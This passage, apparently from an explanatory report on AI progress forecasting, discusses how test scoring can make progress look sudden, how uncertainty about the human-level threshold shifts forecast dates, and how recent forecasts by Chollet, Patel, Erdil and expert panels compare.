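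Those estimates are uncertain, because Romero and colleagues used language models to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to everyone else. They checked the method by having the models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average. On international school tests in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroup's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the estimates worse on those tests.

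Abstraction is also hard to separate from other demands. Across all the questions, the ratings for abstraction correlated above 0.8 with those on two other scales, and were closely tied to the ratings for logical reasoning and for monitoring one's own thinking. To measure abstraction by itself, researchers would need more questions that demand a lot of it and little else.

The ratings describe the question, but a machine may answer it in a way the raters did not expect. It may have seen a similar puzzle in training, or it may try thousands of possibilities. ADeLe's scale for unusual questions helps with the first problem but not the second. Most jobs also consist of long, connected tasks, not short questions with one right answer. To find a threshold, a study would have to rate the tasks in real jobs, then test systems that differ in abstraction but have the same memory, tools and computing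 power. The threshold for a job would be the level of abstraction above which these systems match the people who do it.

### How scoring can make progress look sudden

The way a test awards points could mislead even a forecaster who has a good scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and points out that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If human-level abstraction emerges this way, forecasters will get little warning from trends.

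In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that all-or-nothing measures rise sharply where measures that give partial credit rise smoothly. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

| Chance for each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
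|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model seems to make almost no progress on whole answers as its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70%, but it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding as that chance rises from 80% to 99%. Someone who had recorded the digits separately could have predicted this improvement.

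The squared ratio in ARC-AGI-3's scoring has a similar effect. A machine that finishes every level with four times as many actions as people scores about 6%. If it halves its actions, it scores 25%, and if it halves them again, 100%. Some of the rise from under 1% in March to 100% in November could therefore reflect steadier underlying progress. But the early models also failed to finish most levels, which the squaring doesn't explain.

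According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. For example, when researchers repeat the same training from different random starting points, the resulting networks can fall into two separate groups, one much better than the other. The all-or-nothing score is also sometimes the one that matters. A bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct, so its demand for a machine may rise suddenly even if the machine improves gradually.

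### From a scale to a date

Suppose researchers had a reliable scale on which the best machine now scores 100 and gains 15 points a year. It would reach human-level performance in eight months if that requires a score of 110, and in four years if it requires 160.

The uncertainty about the threshold moves the date by three years and four months. But if the true rate is 10% higher or lower than 15 points a year, the date for reaching 160 moves by about five months at most, and the date for 110 by less than one month. In this example, a forecaster would learn more from narrowing the range for the threshold than from measuring the trend more precisely.

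The scale might also leave out something that human jobs require, such as learning from one day to the next. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 110 and 160. Suppose too that there is a 30% chance that the scale misses a necessary ability, and that machines would then take between five and 15 years to reach human level, with every date in that range equally likely. The table shows how long it takes for the chance of human-level performance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%:

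| Chance that it has arrived | The scale is certainly right | 30% chance that it misses something |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 1 year 2 months |
| 50% | 2 years 4 months | 3 years |
| 90% | 3 years 8 months | 11 years 8 months |

The doubt moves the median by only eight months but adds eight years to the last row. A forecaster who publishes just the median therefore hides most of the effect of this kind of doubt.

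The scale could also mislead in the other direction. If the threshold is 90, machines have had enough abstraction for some time and something else holds them back. The date would then depend on progress in, say, memory, and extending the trend in abstraction would not help estimate it.

Real measures of AI progress differ in this way. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article, compares two general indexes. Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put GPT-6 Astra clearly ahead of 267 other models. The index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecaster would have seen a large advance using the first index and none using the second.

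Scores can also get too close to a test's maximum to measure further progress. By November 17, 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's results. The test was still useful for comparing weaker models, but it could no longer measure how fast the strongest ones were improving.

### What current forecasters expect

None of the best-known recent forecasts gives a level of abstraction as its threshold, and they predict different milestones:

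| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, September 2026 | AI that learns any skill as efficiently as people | Sooner than he had expected |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
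| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |
| Experts, April and May 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |

Chollet changed his forecast after seeing GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. According to Pixel Magazine, he found that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. The results count as evidence about AGI in his sense only if unfamiliar puzzle games are a good sample of the skills people can learn. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Mike Knoop, his colleague at the foundation, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This is compatible with Chollet's new forecast, because the results can be a reason to expect AGI sooner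 without showing that it already exists.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason this forecast changed. The new forecast depends on AI research advancing as mathematics did, and on better AI research then producing whatever other fields need. Either step could fail. A computer can check a proof within hours, while an experiment on a large model can take weeks and its result may be unclear. Even if AI systems become excellent researchers, some abilities may require data that take years to collect.

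Erdil's two forecasts reflect more than one scenario. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them, could produce AI better than any expert within about two years, but Erdil considers this unlikely. The median of 2040 depends more on the scenario in which this feedback is weaker. There, each kind of work can be automated only once its own data, tools and computing power are available, so general skill at abstraction would not be enough to automate everything quickly.

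The last two forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Their median of 2047 assumes that the milestone comes this century. A forecaster who gives that an 80% chance sees only a 40% chance of the milestone coming by the year they name, so their unconditional median would be later. Both groups answered before GPT-6 Astra and the mathematical results of the autumn.

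Patel expects machines to match the best expert in every field at least 17 years before the panel's median forecasts for beating the 90th percentile in non-physical occupations. Patel's milestone seems harder, so the difference in milestones can't explain the gap. The autumn's results may explain some of it, but they can't explain the difference between Patel and Erdil, who gave their forecasts two weeks apart and had seen nearly the same evidence. The two disagree mainly about how far a machine's success in one field will carry over to others.
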